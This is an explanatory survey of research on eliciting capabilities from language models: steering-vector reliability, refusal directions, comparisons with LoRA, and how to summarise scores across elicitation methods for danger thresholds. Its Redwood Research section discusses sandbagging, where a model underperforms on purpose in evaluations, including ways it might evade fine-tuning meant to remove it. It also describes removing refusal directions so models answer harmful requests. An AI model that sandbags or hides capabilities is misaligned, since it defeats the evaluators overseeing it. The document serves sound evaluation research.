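A steering direction can depend on the prompts used to compute it, even when it is measured precisely. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) computed steering vectors for 36 behaviours and attitudes in Llama2-7B-Chat, using seven types of prompt. The types differed in whether they included an answer, an instruction or five worked examples. For the same behaviour, vectors from different prompt types had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Vectors from a single prompt type had cosine similarities above 0.99 across new samples of 200 or more, so sampling noise did not cause the differences between types.

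Scherbakov and colleagues found much closer agreement across five prompt formats, with mean cosines of at least 0.90. They averaged activations over the same story text and changed only the words around it. Braun and colleagues changed the contrast itself, computing some vectors by comparing two answers and others by comparing two sets of instructions. They also recorded activations at a single token, which varied by prompt type.

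Despite these differences, vectors from the seven prompt types steered about equally well on average. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) also found that nearly perpendicular vectors had similar effects.

Steering was also unreliable with all seven prompt types. It made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the test questions. This share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across behaviours, so the choice of behaviour mattered more than the choice of prompt.

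The consistency of the training data best distinguished steerable behaviours. Each training question gives an activation difference between an answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. When the individual differences had high cosine similarity with the average, steering had a larger effect and backfired less often. Steering also worked better when the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector. In a thesis on the same model and datasets, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) concludes that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

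Split-half agreement can be high even when this consistency is low. Suppose the differences for individual questions have equal lengths and pairwise cosines of only 0.04. Each then has a cosine of about 0.2 with the average, so the average describes any one question poorly. But the averages of two halves of 500 questions each would still have a cosine of about 0.95 with each other. An evaluator who reported only the 0.95 could give the impression that the behaviour has a well-defined direction when it doesn't.

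Consistency may also help in choosing where to steer. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) computed the average cosine similarity among 500 activation differences at every layer and found that it tracked where steering worked. The layers where steering worked varied greatly between concepts. If the same holds for capabilities, steering at one fixed layer could elicit one capability well but miss another.

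Braun and colleagues measured shifts in the probabilities of multiple-choice answers about attitudes and personality. Eliciting a skill is harder because the model must produce competent work while steering alters its activations. When Scherbakov and colleagues steered written responses, stronger steering made the target concept more evident but the text less relevant and less fluent. At the strongest setting, 47 per cent of Qwen's responses steered towards the second concept in each pair were highly repetitive. On a capability test, such responses would count as failures even if the vector had activated the right knowledge.

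## Does a wide spread of directions mean that there are several capabilities?

Several experiments have found that different directions in activation space often have the same effect on what a model does. A wide spread of steering vectors for one capability is therefore not enough to show that the model has several capabilities, each with its own direction. If it did have several, a single score would combine capabilities that should be measured separately.

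### Eight hundred vectors with one effect

In 2024, a researcher looked for perpendicular steering vectors with the same effect on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model whose activations have 2,048 dimensions. The researcher started with a vector that made the model answer in Python code when added at layer 8, then trained new vectors one at a time to produce the same average activations at layer 16 on one prompt. After every training step, the researcher removed any part of the new vector that lay along any of the earlier vectors, to keep it perpendicular to all of them.

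The search produced 1,558 vectors before the new ones shrank to zero. Roughly the first 800 made the model write code, including on other prompts. Most of those after about the thousandth did not. Eight hundred perpendicular directions have a participation ratio of 800, the maximum for that many vectors, even though these all produce the same behaviour.

One reply was that every vector might contain a little of a single "true" code direction. Eight hundred perpendicular vectors can have a typical cosine of at most 1/√800, or about 0.035, with that direction. The new vectors were about 20 units long, so each could push the activations about 20 × 0.035 = 0.7 units along it. The original vector was 7 units long and would need a cosine of 0.1 to push as far. This would explain why the new vectors stopped working when the researcher shrank them to 7 units.

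Averages of the vectors also supported this reply. The average of the first 20 made the model refuse to write code, but an average of 20 perpendicular vectors, each 20 units long, has a length of only 20/√20, or about 4.5 units. When the researcher rescaled the averages to 20 units, they produced code again, as one would expect if the vectors share a component. The results were less clear for three other behaviours the researcher tried.

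A shared component probably doesn't explain everything. In 2,048 dimensions, about one in 18 random directions has a cosine of at least 0.035 with any given direction. If the shared component were enough on its own, about one in 18 random vectors of the same length would also make the model write code, which seems far too many.

Another reply was that the layers between 8 and 16 are nonlinear and can turn very different inputs into nearly the same output. A reader checked this and found that the activations at layer 16 were very similar under the different code vectors, but not under random ones. The code vectors were trained to produce that similarity, so finding it confirms only that the training worked. However, the cosine does depend on the layer, since the same interventions were perpendicular at layer 8 and nearly parallel at layer 16.

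### Differences that later layers ignore

A more general argument comes from Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. A small steering vector *v* changes the model's output approximately in proportion to its length:

output(*v*) ≈ output(0) + *J* · *v*.

The output is a list of scores, one for each possible next token, and each entry of the matrix *J* measures how strongly one coordinate of the activations affects one score. If some vector *w* has no effect on the output of the later layers, then *J* · *w* = 0, and *v*, *v* + *w*, *v* + 2*w* and infinitely many other vectors give the same output. No test of the model's behaviour can distinguish them.

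Suppose the activations had two coordinates and only the first affected the output. The vectors (1, 5) and (1, −5) would have the same effect, although they point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine of −24/26, or −0.92.

The argument is sound if ignored directions exist, but the evidence for them is weaker. *J* changes with the prompt, so the later layers would have to ignore *w* on every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath counted the directions in which activations varied over 200 prompts and found about 60 out of 4,096 in a Llama model, but they did not measure *J*. Also, 200 points can vary in at most 199 directions, so most of the space would have looked unused in any model of that size.

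Venkatesh and Kurapath also steered two models towards five traits, such as formality and politeness, and measured each trait with a classifier. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector changed the trait scores by 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average, which they count as negligible. But the sum still contains the whole original vector, so the test cannot show that a perpendicular vector would work on its own. In another check, they added a perpendicular vector as long as the original. The resulting change in next-token scores was 54 to 105 per cent as large as the change from steering alone, so the added vector affected what the later layers computed.

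Their comparison of two ways of computing a vector is more relevant to elicitation methods. One vector was the difference of averages and the other was the first principal component of the activations, both from the same examples. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. Such similar scores could mean that both vectors work or that neither moved the trait much, and comparing the two vectors alone cannot rule out the second explanation.

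### Perpendicular vectors for reasoning

Writing code and sounding polite are ways of answering rather than skills. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to a capability in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*. They took models that reinforcement learning had made better at mathematics, science, programming and following instructions, and trained steering vectors to give the models from before that training the same improvement. One vector per layer, the same for every input, recovered over 85 per cent of the gain on most tasks.

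They then trained a second set of vectors, perpendicular to the first at every layer they steered, then a third perpendicular to both, and so on, and tested each set alone. On a science test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 67.5 per cent with the first set and 62.0 per cent with the eighth. An evaluator who had found only the eighth set would have measured a score 5.5 points below the best.

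However, accuracy generally fell from one set to the next, and faster in smaller models. When Cai and colleagues varied the training, the first directions from different runs also resembled each other more than they resembled the later directions. These results suggest that the model has a best direction for the skill and many usable alternatives.

The effective vectors lay mostly in directions along which activations normally vary little. Venkatesh and Kurapath had treated such directions as ignored by the later layers, but this result suggests that the later layers respond to many of them.

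### Eleven kinds of refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues claimed that a single direction largely controls refusal. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them answer harmful ones. The cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found had already cast doubt on whether there is only one such direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model uses different directions when it refuses for different reasons. They computed 11 directions, for categories such as hate speech, requests too vague to answer, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and requests that treat the model as a person.

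In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for refusals on safety grounds formed one cluster, and those for refusals about missing information or abilities formed another. Each direction came from only 32 prompts per side, and noise from such small samples lowers the cosines. But ten of the 11 directions used harmless prompts from the same pool for the subtraction, which raises the cosines.

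Joad and colleagues then added or removed each direction and counted refusals. The table gives some of their results for Qwen-7B-Chat as percentages. They chose test requests so that, before steering, the model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. The last column gives the share of initially refused harmful requests that the model stopped refusing after the direction was removed.

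| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after adding it | Harmless requests refused after adding it | Refusals lost after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests that look harmful | 96 | 100 | 73.5 |
| Safety (one of two sets) | 93 | 98 | 59.5 |
| Safety (the other set) | 94 | 97 | 12.5 |
| Hate speech | 97 | 100 | 6.5 |
| Incomplete requests | 50 | 47 | 1.3 |
| Tasks beyond the model's abilities | 97 | 100 | 0.9 |

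Adding almost any of the directions made the model refuse nearly everything, harmful or not. An exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which had no clear effect in Qwen but worked in Gemma. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as one shared control, which increases refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. But when a model refuses everything, differences between directions are hard to see. With weaker steering, the directions still showed much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, although those unrelated to safety took effect somewhat more gradually.

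Removing the directions gave a very different result. In Qwen, the share of refusals lost ranged from 0.9 to 73.5 per cent, depending on the direction removed. In Gemma, it never exceeded 14.1 per cent for a single direction. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal eliminated 70 to 87 per cent of refusals across the three models, more than any single direction did in each model. Joad and colleagues write that safety refusals collapsed when they removed a safety direction, which is hard to reconcile with the 12.5 per cent in the table.

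Refusal therefore seems to have one dimension when researchers add directions and several when they remove them. A single direction explains fairly well how often a steered model refuses, but it explains less well what produces refusals in the first place, and it doesn't explain their content. Steering with the direction for requests that treat the model as a person made the model stress that it was not human, while the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. A score that only counts refusals would miss these differences.

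Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for a cause. These networks break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features were active across most kinds of refusal, and others in only one or a few. Directions that share the first group of features but differ in the second could have moderate cosine similarity to each other and still produce the same number of refusals.

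### Five traits and a doubtful common factor

The steering vectors in Yap (2026), *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, were much further apart. Yap computed vectors for five traits of Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B when it acts as an agent: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference to the user. The largest cosine between any two was 0.086. Yet in 50 simulated scenarios, all five vectors mainly made the model less likely to ask the user for help. Yap concludes that they act on "one agency axis" rather than five traits.

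The way the study measured autonomy weakens this conclusion. A run counted as autonomous if the model never asked the user anything, even if the model had stopped using its tools. The vectors for persistence and risk had the largest effects on this measure, 1.29 standard deviations each, but they never made the model significantly more active. At the best setting for the risk vector, the model used no tools in 70 per cent of scenarios, compared with 38 per cent without steering. Even the vector for deference made the model defer less. Some of the shared effect may come from disrupting the model, and random vectors of the same length might produce it too.

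The cosines are also hard to interpret because most of the vectors act at different layers. Only the tool-use and risk vectors share a layer, and their cosine is −0.065. The tool-use vector made the model use more tools, while the risk vector only suppressed activity. This pair fits the idea that perpendicular directions have different effects.

Even so, the vectors for autonomy, tool use and deference all made the model take more actions of its own. The autonomy vector, for example, raised the number of such actions from 0.3 to 2.1 per scenario. But the kind of action differed. Running code made up 48 per cent of all tool calls with the autonomy vector, while web searches made up 88 per cent with the tool-use vector. Whether the three vectors seem to reflect one trait or three depends on whether we count the actions or sort them by type.

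### Three methods compared

The studies so far compared steering vectors with one another. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, compared different kinds of elicitation methods, which bears more directly on whether one score can represent them. They recorded how LoRA fine-tuning changed the model's activations for each input. The changes pointed in much the same direction across inputs, with an average cosine of 0.91 to their mean. They therefore trained a "shift adapter", which adds the same vector to a layer's activations for every input, with one vector per layer.

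Across 18 models and 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, average accuracy was 0.746 with the constant shift, 0.745 with LoRA, and 0.620 without adaptation. For each model, average accuracy differed by at most 0.011 between the two methods. One model's lead over another can therefore change by at most 0.022, so both methods must rank the models in the same order, apart from near ties. One score could represent both methods for ranking models and for most thresholds.

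The directions agreed much less closely than the scores. The average cosine between the constant shift and the shared part of LoRA's change was 0.64, an angle of about 50 degrees. A LoRA with random weights gave 0.06, so the agreement was far above chance. Still, someone who saw only the cosine of 0.64 could easily expect the two methods to give different results.

Gröger and colleagues also measured how far they could turn a constant shift before it stopped working, using nine simpler behaviours such as answering in a particular language. A turn of 34 degrees kept 90 per cent of the gain, and a turn of 50 degrees kept half. On the same behaviours, the shift and the shared part of LoRA's change were 58 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.53). LoRA's direction looks more like a second solution than an inaccurate copy of the shift, because its shared part kept 86 per cent of LoRA's gain on its own,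 whereas an inaccurate copy at that angle should have lost more than half. The direction of the turn also mattered, since turning one trait's vector towards another's halved the gain after only 26 degrees.

Worked examples in the prompt changed the activations, on average, in a direction nearly perpendicular to LoRA's, and more of their effect depended on the particular input. Gröger and colleagues conclude that prompting with examples produces similar behaviours in a different way. The changes from the two methods became more alike in later layers, as did the code vectors, which were perpendicular at layer 8 and nearly parallel at layer 16.

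The constant shift and LoRA do not always perform equally well. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on published versions of OLMo-2-7B from different stages of its training. After 9 billion tokens, LoRA could make the model write in at least 40 of 42 writing systems, and a constant shift in only 7 or 8. By 105 billion tokens, the two methods did about equally well. Cai and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a model to imitate teachers that were less and less like it. Steering, LoRA and full fine-tuning performed comparably when the teachers were similar to the model, but full fine-tuning did best and steering worst when they were dissimilar. Methods may therefore give similar results on models that already have a capability and different results on models that have only part of it, which could include those nearest a danger threshold.

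Steering results also depend on how researchers find the vector. Across the nine behaviours, the trained shift produced the intended behaviour 68 per cent of the time on average, compared with 17 per cent for the best of three standard ways of computing a vector from activations. Steering may therefore have failed on some locked models more because of the particular vectors used than because of a limit of steering in general.

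### Equal scores with different reach

Methods can also differ when their scores are equal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) gave a language model an arbitrary task that no model could have learned from its training text. Given four whole numbers, it had to predict the four outputs of a small neural network with random weights. They fine-tuned a teacher model on 50,000 examples. They then trained a student, which started as an identical copy of the original model, on unrelated text from the teacher that contained no digits. The student still learned part of the skill, an effect known as subliminal learning.

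For comparison, Dubiński and colleagues trained a steering vector for the original model directly on examples of the task. The table shows how much of the variance in the correct answers each method's predictions explain. Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting the mean of the correct answers scores 0.

| Inputs | Steering vector | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers, as in training | 0.39 | 0.38 |
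| The same numbers plus 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Whole numbers written as words | −0.13 | 0.16 |

On familiar inputs the two methods look equivalent, so an evaluator would have no reason to report them separately. But adding 0.5 to every number cut the steering vector's score by almost three quarters and the student's by about one quarter. When the numbers were written as words, the steered model did worse than a model that always gave the average answer.

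The comparison does not isolate steering as the cause. Dubiński and colleagues fitted the vector in 16 passes over the task's examples, while the student never saw the task and so could not overfit to whole numbers. The vector also acted at only one layer and one token, whereas the constant shift in Gröger and colleagues' study acts at every layer and token. A more flexible vector might have performed better.

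A second task, counting how often a letter occurs in a list of words, gave a similar result, although here the scores already differed on familiar inputs. When the answers were between 0 and 10, as in training, the best student was right 59.8 per cent of the time and the steered model 48.8 per cent. When the answers were between 11 and 15, the student was right 11.1 per cent of the time and the steered model was never right.

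The same problem could affect a test of hacking. A model might solve equally many practice tasks with either of two elicitation methods, while only one method works on systems unlike those in the practice set. The practice scores would then understate how much the methods differ for an attacker facing an unfamiliar system.

### What held-out tasks add to the geometry

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) is the most direct test of whether geometry predicts behaviour. Raj computed directions for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and a tendency to make things up, in four models. For each pair of behaviours, Raj compared the cosine of the two directions with how much steering one behaviour changed the other. The cosines predicted these side effects only modestly better than chance. Cai and colleagues likewise found that training on one reasoning task tended to help more with another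 when the directions for the two tasks were more alike. A cosine therefore gives some information about what two directions have in common, but too little to replace measuring their effects.

An invented example shows what such a measurement could settle. Suppose two perpendicular directions, P and Q, each raise a model's score on a mixed hacking test from 20 to 35. The evaluator then applies each direction to two new sets of tasks, one on finding flaws and one on exploiting them. Without steering, the model scores 20 on both sets.

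| | Finding flaws | Exploiting flaws |
|---|---|---|
| First case: P | 35 | 35 |
| First case: Q | 35 | 35 |
| Second case: P | 50 | 20 |
| Second case: Q | 20 | 50 |

In the first case, P and Q seem to elicit the same capability in different ways. In the second, they elicit different skills that the mixed test had combined. In both cases, the cosine is zero and the two scores on the mixed test are equal, so we can distinguish the cases only by scoring the new tasks by kind.

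Those tasks need to cover more than the skill in question. Raj chose steering strengths that kept scores on three general benchmarks within a set limit, and found that these strengths could still damage abilities the benchmarks did not test. A direction that seems to bring out only one skill may have suppressed another that a hacking task also needs.

Even this would describe only one model, so the evaluator would also have to check whether the models that gain most from one method gain most from the other. Of these studies, only the one by Gröger and colleagues makes this comparison across many models. In that study, two methods about 50 degrees apart gave nearly identical scores for every model.

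If two methods agree on held-out tasks, the cosine between their directions may still help predict how far that agreement extends. Methods that change a model's activations in the same way should be more likely to succeed and fail together on untested tasks. The shifted-input experiment would have been a good test of this, but Dubiński and colleagues compared the two methods only by their scores.

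None of these studies measured a dangerous capability directly. The closest were those on programming, science questions and refusal. The 800 code vectors are still a counterexample to the general claim that many directions mean many capabilities. They don't show whether perpendicular directions for hacking, or for hazardous biology, would also lead to the same skill. Finding out would require applying such directions to several models and scoring the results on tasks that weren't used to find the directions.

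## What should be reported when one score is not enough?

An evaluator who has tested several models with several elicitation methods can publish the average over methods, the highest score, an estimate of a common factor, a profile that lists every score, or a curve of score against the attacker's effort. The first three each give one number per model, and which model appears most dangerous can depend on which of them is used.

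### Three summaries of one score matrix

The table gives the scores of three invented models on the same hacking test, followed by three ways of summarising each row.

| Model | Prompting | Scaffolding | Steering | Fine-tuning | Average | Highest | Factor estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 54 | 30 | 38 | 43 | 54 | 48.4 |
| Y | 40 | 44 | 44 | 56 | 46 | 56 | 43.6 |
| Z | 20 | 24 | 30 | 90 | 41 | 90 | 29.6 |

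The factor estimate comes from the one-factor model, in which every method measures the same capability with some error. Three AI models are too few to fit it, so suppose the evaluator fitted it to many earlier ones and found that all four methods had a starting level of 0 and a loading of 1. The typical error was 5 points for prompting and scaffolding and 10 for steering and fine-tuning. The standard estimate weights each score in proportion to one over its squared error, which gives weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. For X, the estimate is 0.4 × 50 + 0.4 × 54 + 0.1 × 30 + 0.1 × 38 = 48.4.

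X is the most dangerous model by the factor estimate, Y by the average and Z by the highest score. Z ranks as the least dangerous on the other two summaries, so a developer who chose which summary to report after seeing the results could present Z as the safest of the three.

The average is the score an attacker would expect from picking a method at random, but real attackers can look for the method that works best. The average also depends on which methods the evaluator included. If the evaluator replaced steering with a second style of prompting that gave the same scores as the first, the averages would be 48, 45 and 38.5, and X would overtake Y.

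The factor estimate reduces noise, and it should predict scores under similar methods well if one factor explains the data. One factor clearly doesn't explain the data for Z, whose fine-tuning score is about 60 points above its estimate, or six times the typical error. Either something went wrong in that run or Z has a capability that the other methods miss. The decision about safeguards depends on which is true, but the estimate gives the fine-tuning score a weight of only 0.1. Anyone who publishes a factor estimate should therefore also publish how far each score lies from it.

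A profile keeps all four scores but doesn't rank these models, because none of them matches or beats another under every method. A curve also shows what an attacker needs to reach each score. Someone who can only write prompts gets 50 from X, 40 from Y and 20 from Z. Adding a scaffold brings the best scores to 54, 44 and 24. For someone who can also use steering and fine-tuning, they are 54, 56 and 90. If the danger threshold is 60, only Z exceeds it, and only for attackers who can fine-tune. Z's developer could therefore concentrate on protecting the weights and restricting fine-tuning, which the highest score alone would not suggest.

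Such curves are harder to produce than they seem from this example. AISI plots score against token budget, but skill, money and access to the weights have no common unit for the horizontal axis. An evaluator may have to publish a separate curve for each kind of access.

### When does the highest score bound the risk?

Even the highest score, which seems the natural choice for a cautious developer, is only a lower bound on capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore concludes that security must cover the capabilities a model has demonstrated, plus a margin of unknown size.

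Redwood Research sets a more demanding goal. It defines a capability evaluation as one that puts an upper bound on how badly a model will score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The measure might be how many hidden security flaws the model inserts into a company's code each month. Evaluators build a similar task, elicit the model's best performance on it, and extrapolate to the real deployment.

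A developer can bound the risk from misuse by having a red team attack the model, if the red team is at least as capable as the people who might misuse it. A hundred full-time contractors, for example, probably have more labour and skill than all the lone terrorists who might try. The comparison goes out of date when better scaffolds or training methods appear, but a developer who keeps the weights secure can repeat the evaluation and respond.

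Setting an upper limit on what the model will do of its own accord is harder, because it may underperform in the evaluation but not in deployment. Besides sandbagging, Redwood Research mentions two possible reasons for underperformance, a remaining aversion to harmful tasks and a habit of imitating humans, who might not find the approach that suits a model best. A developer who only prompts a helpful-only model has to argue that the model's training removed these behaviours. That is plausible for a general aversion to harm, which would have appeared during training too, but less so for sandbagging on only a few strategically important tasks.

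The developer could argue that such sandbagging is unlikely because the model cannot work out the strategy, or because its scores follow the trend of earlier models. The trend helps little when nobody knows what score to expect, as in Redwood Research's example of a model manipulating its own activations to fool a probe.

Fine-tuning on the dangerous task can remove sandbagging, but only if the model also sandbags on the training tasks. Suppose a developer randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that this task is not in the training set. Something similar happened in AISI's auditing game, where training Oak, the selective sandbagger, on reasoning and coding did not improve its capture-the-flag score. Developers may also deliberately choose training tasks that differ from the test tasks,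 to avoid teaching the skill they want to measure, which makes this failure more likely.

The training must also reward better performance, which it won't do if human graders cannot recognise the model's best work or if human demonstrations are worse than what the model can do. Demonstrations can even lower a model's score by teaching it a strategy that doesn't suit it. Redwood Research notes that models working on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, called the scoring function about eight times as often as people did.

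Finally, training has to change the behaviour it penalises. If sandbagging is rare, it may affect the training loss too little for training to change it. A model may also distinguish text it wrote from text it did not, so that it imitates demonstrations during training but underperforms when it generates its own text. Switching irregularly between human and model text in the demonstrations might prevent this.

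Most of these failures are conjectures, and Redwood Research calls how well elicitation works "a messy empirical question". It expects that a few examples would be enough to remove a simple habit such as sandbagging, which is consistent with the results on password-locked models. A developer can allow for some remaining underperformance with a safety margin, but its size depends on the same uncertain assumptions.

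### Noise in the maximum

The highest score also rises when an evaluator tries more methods, even if none is better than the rest. If the methods are equally good and have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest of four scores exceeds the true value by 1.03 standard errors on average, and the highest of twenty by 1.87. With a standard error of 3 points, the highest scores of two equally capable models would differ by about 2.5 points on average if one model were tested with four methods and the other with twenty.

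An evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the best method on half of the tasks and reporting that method's score on the other half. This correction removes only the inflation from noise. If there is a better method that nobody tried, the corrected score may still be far too low.

In the online discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?*, one contributor suggests forecasting a range instead of a single score. Developers would estimate a distribution of the model's capabilities and treat the model differently if the distribution's 95 per cent upper bound crossed the threshold. This makes the uncertainty explicit, but someone still has to estimate how much future elicitation methods could add to the measured capabilities.

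### Bounds from both sides

Liu (2026), in *LLM Capability Limits*, proposes measuring the gap between what evaluators have elicited and what they have not ruled out. The theory describes a system by its policies, where a policy gives the probability of each action in every situation on a fixed list. Evaluators find policies that the system can carry out, and mixtures of these form an inner envelope. They also set probe tasks and estimate the lowest average loss the system could achieve on each. They rule out any policy that would achieve a lower loss than this on any probe, and the remaining policies form an outer envelope. The system's true capability lies between the two envelopes.

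In one dimension, an inner limit of 60 and an outer limit of 75 would mean that the elicitation gap is at most 15. More generally, let *δ* be the distance between the envelopes, *a* the number of possible actions and *L* the largest possible loss. For any other objective defined on the same situations and actions, the best losses calculated from the two envelopes then differ by at most

*L* · √*a* · *δ*.

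With four actions, a maximum loss of 1 and a distance of 0.05, the difference is at most 0.1. An evaluator could stop looking for better methods once this bound is small enough.

The number of probes makes this impractical for all but tiny problems. For ten questions with four options each, Liu's formula for a sufficient number of probes gives about 10⁷⁰ at a distance of 0.1. Exact, deterministic procedures may need far fewer, but Liu's lower bound on the number they need still grows about 23,000-fold each time the permitted distance halves. Liu also proves that no finite number of probes can reduce the worst-case error if the tasks are so varied that no single task has a positive probability of recurring.

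The outer envelope also depends on finding a nearly optimal policy for every probe, which is the problem elicitation has not solved. A sandbagging model could make the limits look lower than they are, so the gap would seem to close while the capability remained hidden. These are theoretical results, and nobody appears to have computed such envelopes for a dangerous capability.

### Keeping knowledge, resistance and harm apart

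The profile in *FUSE* separates stages of misuse instead of elicitation methods. It has one entry for hazardous knowledge, one for resistance to repeated pressure, and a pair of numbers for harm: how often the model withholds an answer and how harmful its answers are when it gives them. Jin and colleagues decline to add the entries because they have different units. Knowledge is measured on a statistical scale of ability, a grader scores resistance and harmfulness in points, and withholding is a proportion.

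Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3, for example, have almost the same average knowledge, but Opus 4 scores 29.7 points higher on resistance.

Jin and colleagues do combine the two harm numbers into an expected harm:

expected harm = (1 − share withheld) × harmfulness of the answers.

Even this simple rule requires a decision about how to count empty replies. Some commercial services return them, apparently because a filter outside the model has removed the answer. One version of the calculation counts empty replies as safe. The other counts only written refusals as safe and assumes that the missing answers would have been as harmful as the rest.

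| Model | Answers withheld (%) | Harmfulness when it answers | Expected harm, silence counted as safe | Expected harm, only refusals counted as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.0 | 75.7 | 58.3 | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.0 | 78.0 | 63.9 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0 | 72.8 | 64.1 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10.5 | 77.1 | 69.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.0 | 69.6 | 69.6 | 69.6 |

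Of the twelve models in the study, Claude Opus 4.8 has the third-lowest expected harm if a missing answer is counted as safe, and the highest if it is not. The first score is appropriate for an attacker who has to use the filtered service, while the second is closer to what an attacker might get without the filter. Neither score measures the absolute level of danger, because a language model graded the answers more severely than human experts did.

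Reporting a profile doesn't remove the need for a rule for combining its entries. Suppose a model has extensive hazardous knowledge and strong resistance. A regulator could require safeguards whenever knowledge is high, or only when knowledge is high and resistance is low. Only the first rule would require safeguards for this model, and it makes more sense if attackers might obtain the weights and train the resistance away. Regulators who receive only the profile will each combine the entries by some rule, perhaps without stating it.

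A single entry can also combine scores for different kinds of questions. Only 304 of the 3,773 knowledge questions in *FUSE* concern specific hazards, and most of the rest test the underlying science. When Jin and colleagues scored the 304 separately, the top-scoring model changed from GPT-5.5 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The gap of 1.3 points was smaller than its margin of error, so the new ranking is weak evidence of a real difference. Still, a general science score measures hazardous knowledge only indirectly.

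### Average and fluctuation

A less detailed alternative to a profile is to report the average together with how much the scores vary. Song, An and colleagues (2026), in *CreditAudit*, did this for 13 models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. They varied the system prompt in routine ways, such as telling the model to be concise or to output only the letter of its answer. If *S*(*t*) is a model's score with prompt *t*, averaged over the benchmarks, and there are *T* prompts, they report

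*μ* = Σ*S*(*t*) / *T* and *σ* = √(Σ(*S*(*t*) − *μ*)² / (*T* − 1)).

The fluctuation *σ* ranged from 0.63 to 2.63 points. The steadiest quarter of models received the grade AAA, and the least steady quarter received BBB. For applications that call a model many times, or in which failure would have serious consequences, Song and colleagues recommend prioritizing low fluctuation over a high average.

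Averaging over benchmarks can hide much of the fluctuation. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had an overall *σ* of 2.63, but its *σ* on one benchmark was 11.07. That benchmark makes up a third of the average, so on its own it would give the average a *σ* of 3.7. Opposite changes on the other two benchmarks must have cancelled part of this.

Steadiness matters to a customer who wants a model that works under any reasonable prompt, but it is not the main concern for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker needs only one prompt that works. Fluctuation also doesn't show whether the outlying scores are high or low. A model that scores 60, 60, 60 and 20 and another that scores 40, 40, 40 and 80 both have an average of 50 and a fluctuation of 20, but their highest scores are 60 and 80. In the invented matrix, readers could tell from Z's fluctuation of 33 that they shouldn't trust its average, but they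 would need its highest score to know why.

### How developers reach a threshold judgement

Developers often combine their evaluations by judgement rather than by formula. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covers ten kinds of evaluation of Claude Opus 4, including trials of how much it helps people acquire biological weapons, red-teaming by experts and questions about virology. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the level that requires stronger protections, and released it with those protections. A standard of ruling out danger works somewhat like using the highest score, because one worrying result can prevent a developer from ruling danger out.

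Anthropic now distinguishes help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from help with novel ones (CB-2). In June 2026, its *Claude Fable 5* put Mythos 5 above the CB-1 threshold and below the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". According to an outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the same judgement for Mythos 5's successor rested mostly on the model's failure to show expert-level ideas and strategic judgement in red-teaming. That failure is evidence that the model lacks these abilities only if the red team was good enough to elicit them.

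Comparing a model with an earlier one sometimes avoids the problem of combining scores. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, because it scored below Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. If the elicitation was equally good for both models, any reasonable way of combining those scores would rank Sonnet 5 lower. Anthropic also judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. A judgement of Opus 5's risk based on that comparison inherits the uncertainty of the judgement about Mythos 5, which Anthropic had found unclear.

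*Section 2*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's evaluations, reports that since February 2026 the company's policy has put less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. Anthropic already summarizes its cyber results in words. In September 2026, it described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the "strongest overall cyber capabilities" of its released models, although Mythos 5.1 did not beat Opus 5 on every cyber evaluation, only on almost all of them.

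*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes other companies' procedures in its review of twelve developers' published safety policies. Under the OpenAI policy it covers, staff compile evaluation results into a report, an advisory group assesses the capability level and makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide. The leaders can act without the group, but the board can reverse their decisions. OpenAI's "Critical" cyber designation for GPT-6 Astra is also a category rather than a score.

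Such policies are gaining legal weight. Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing its code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a policy that meets specified criteria for managing risk.

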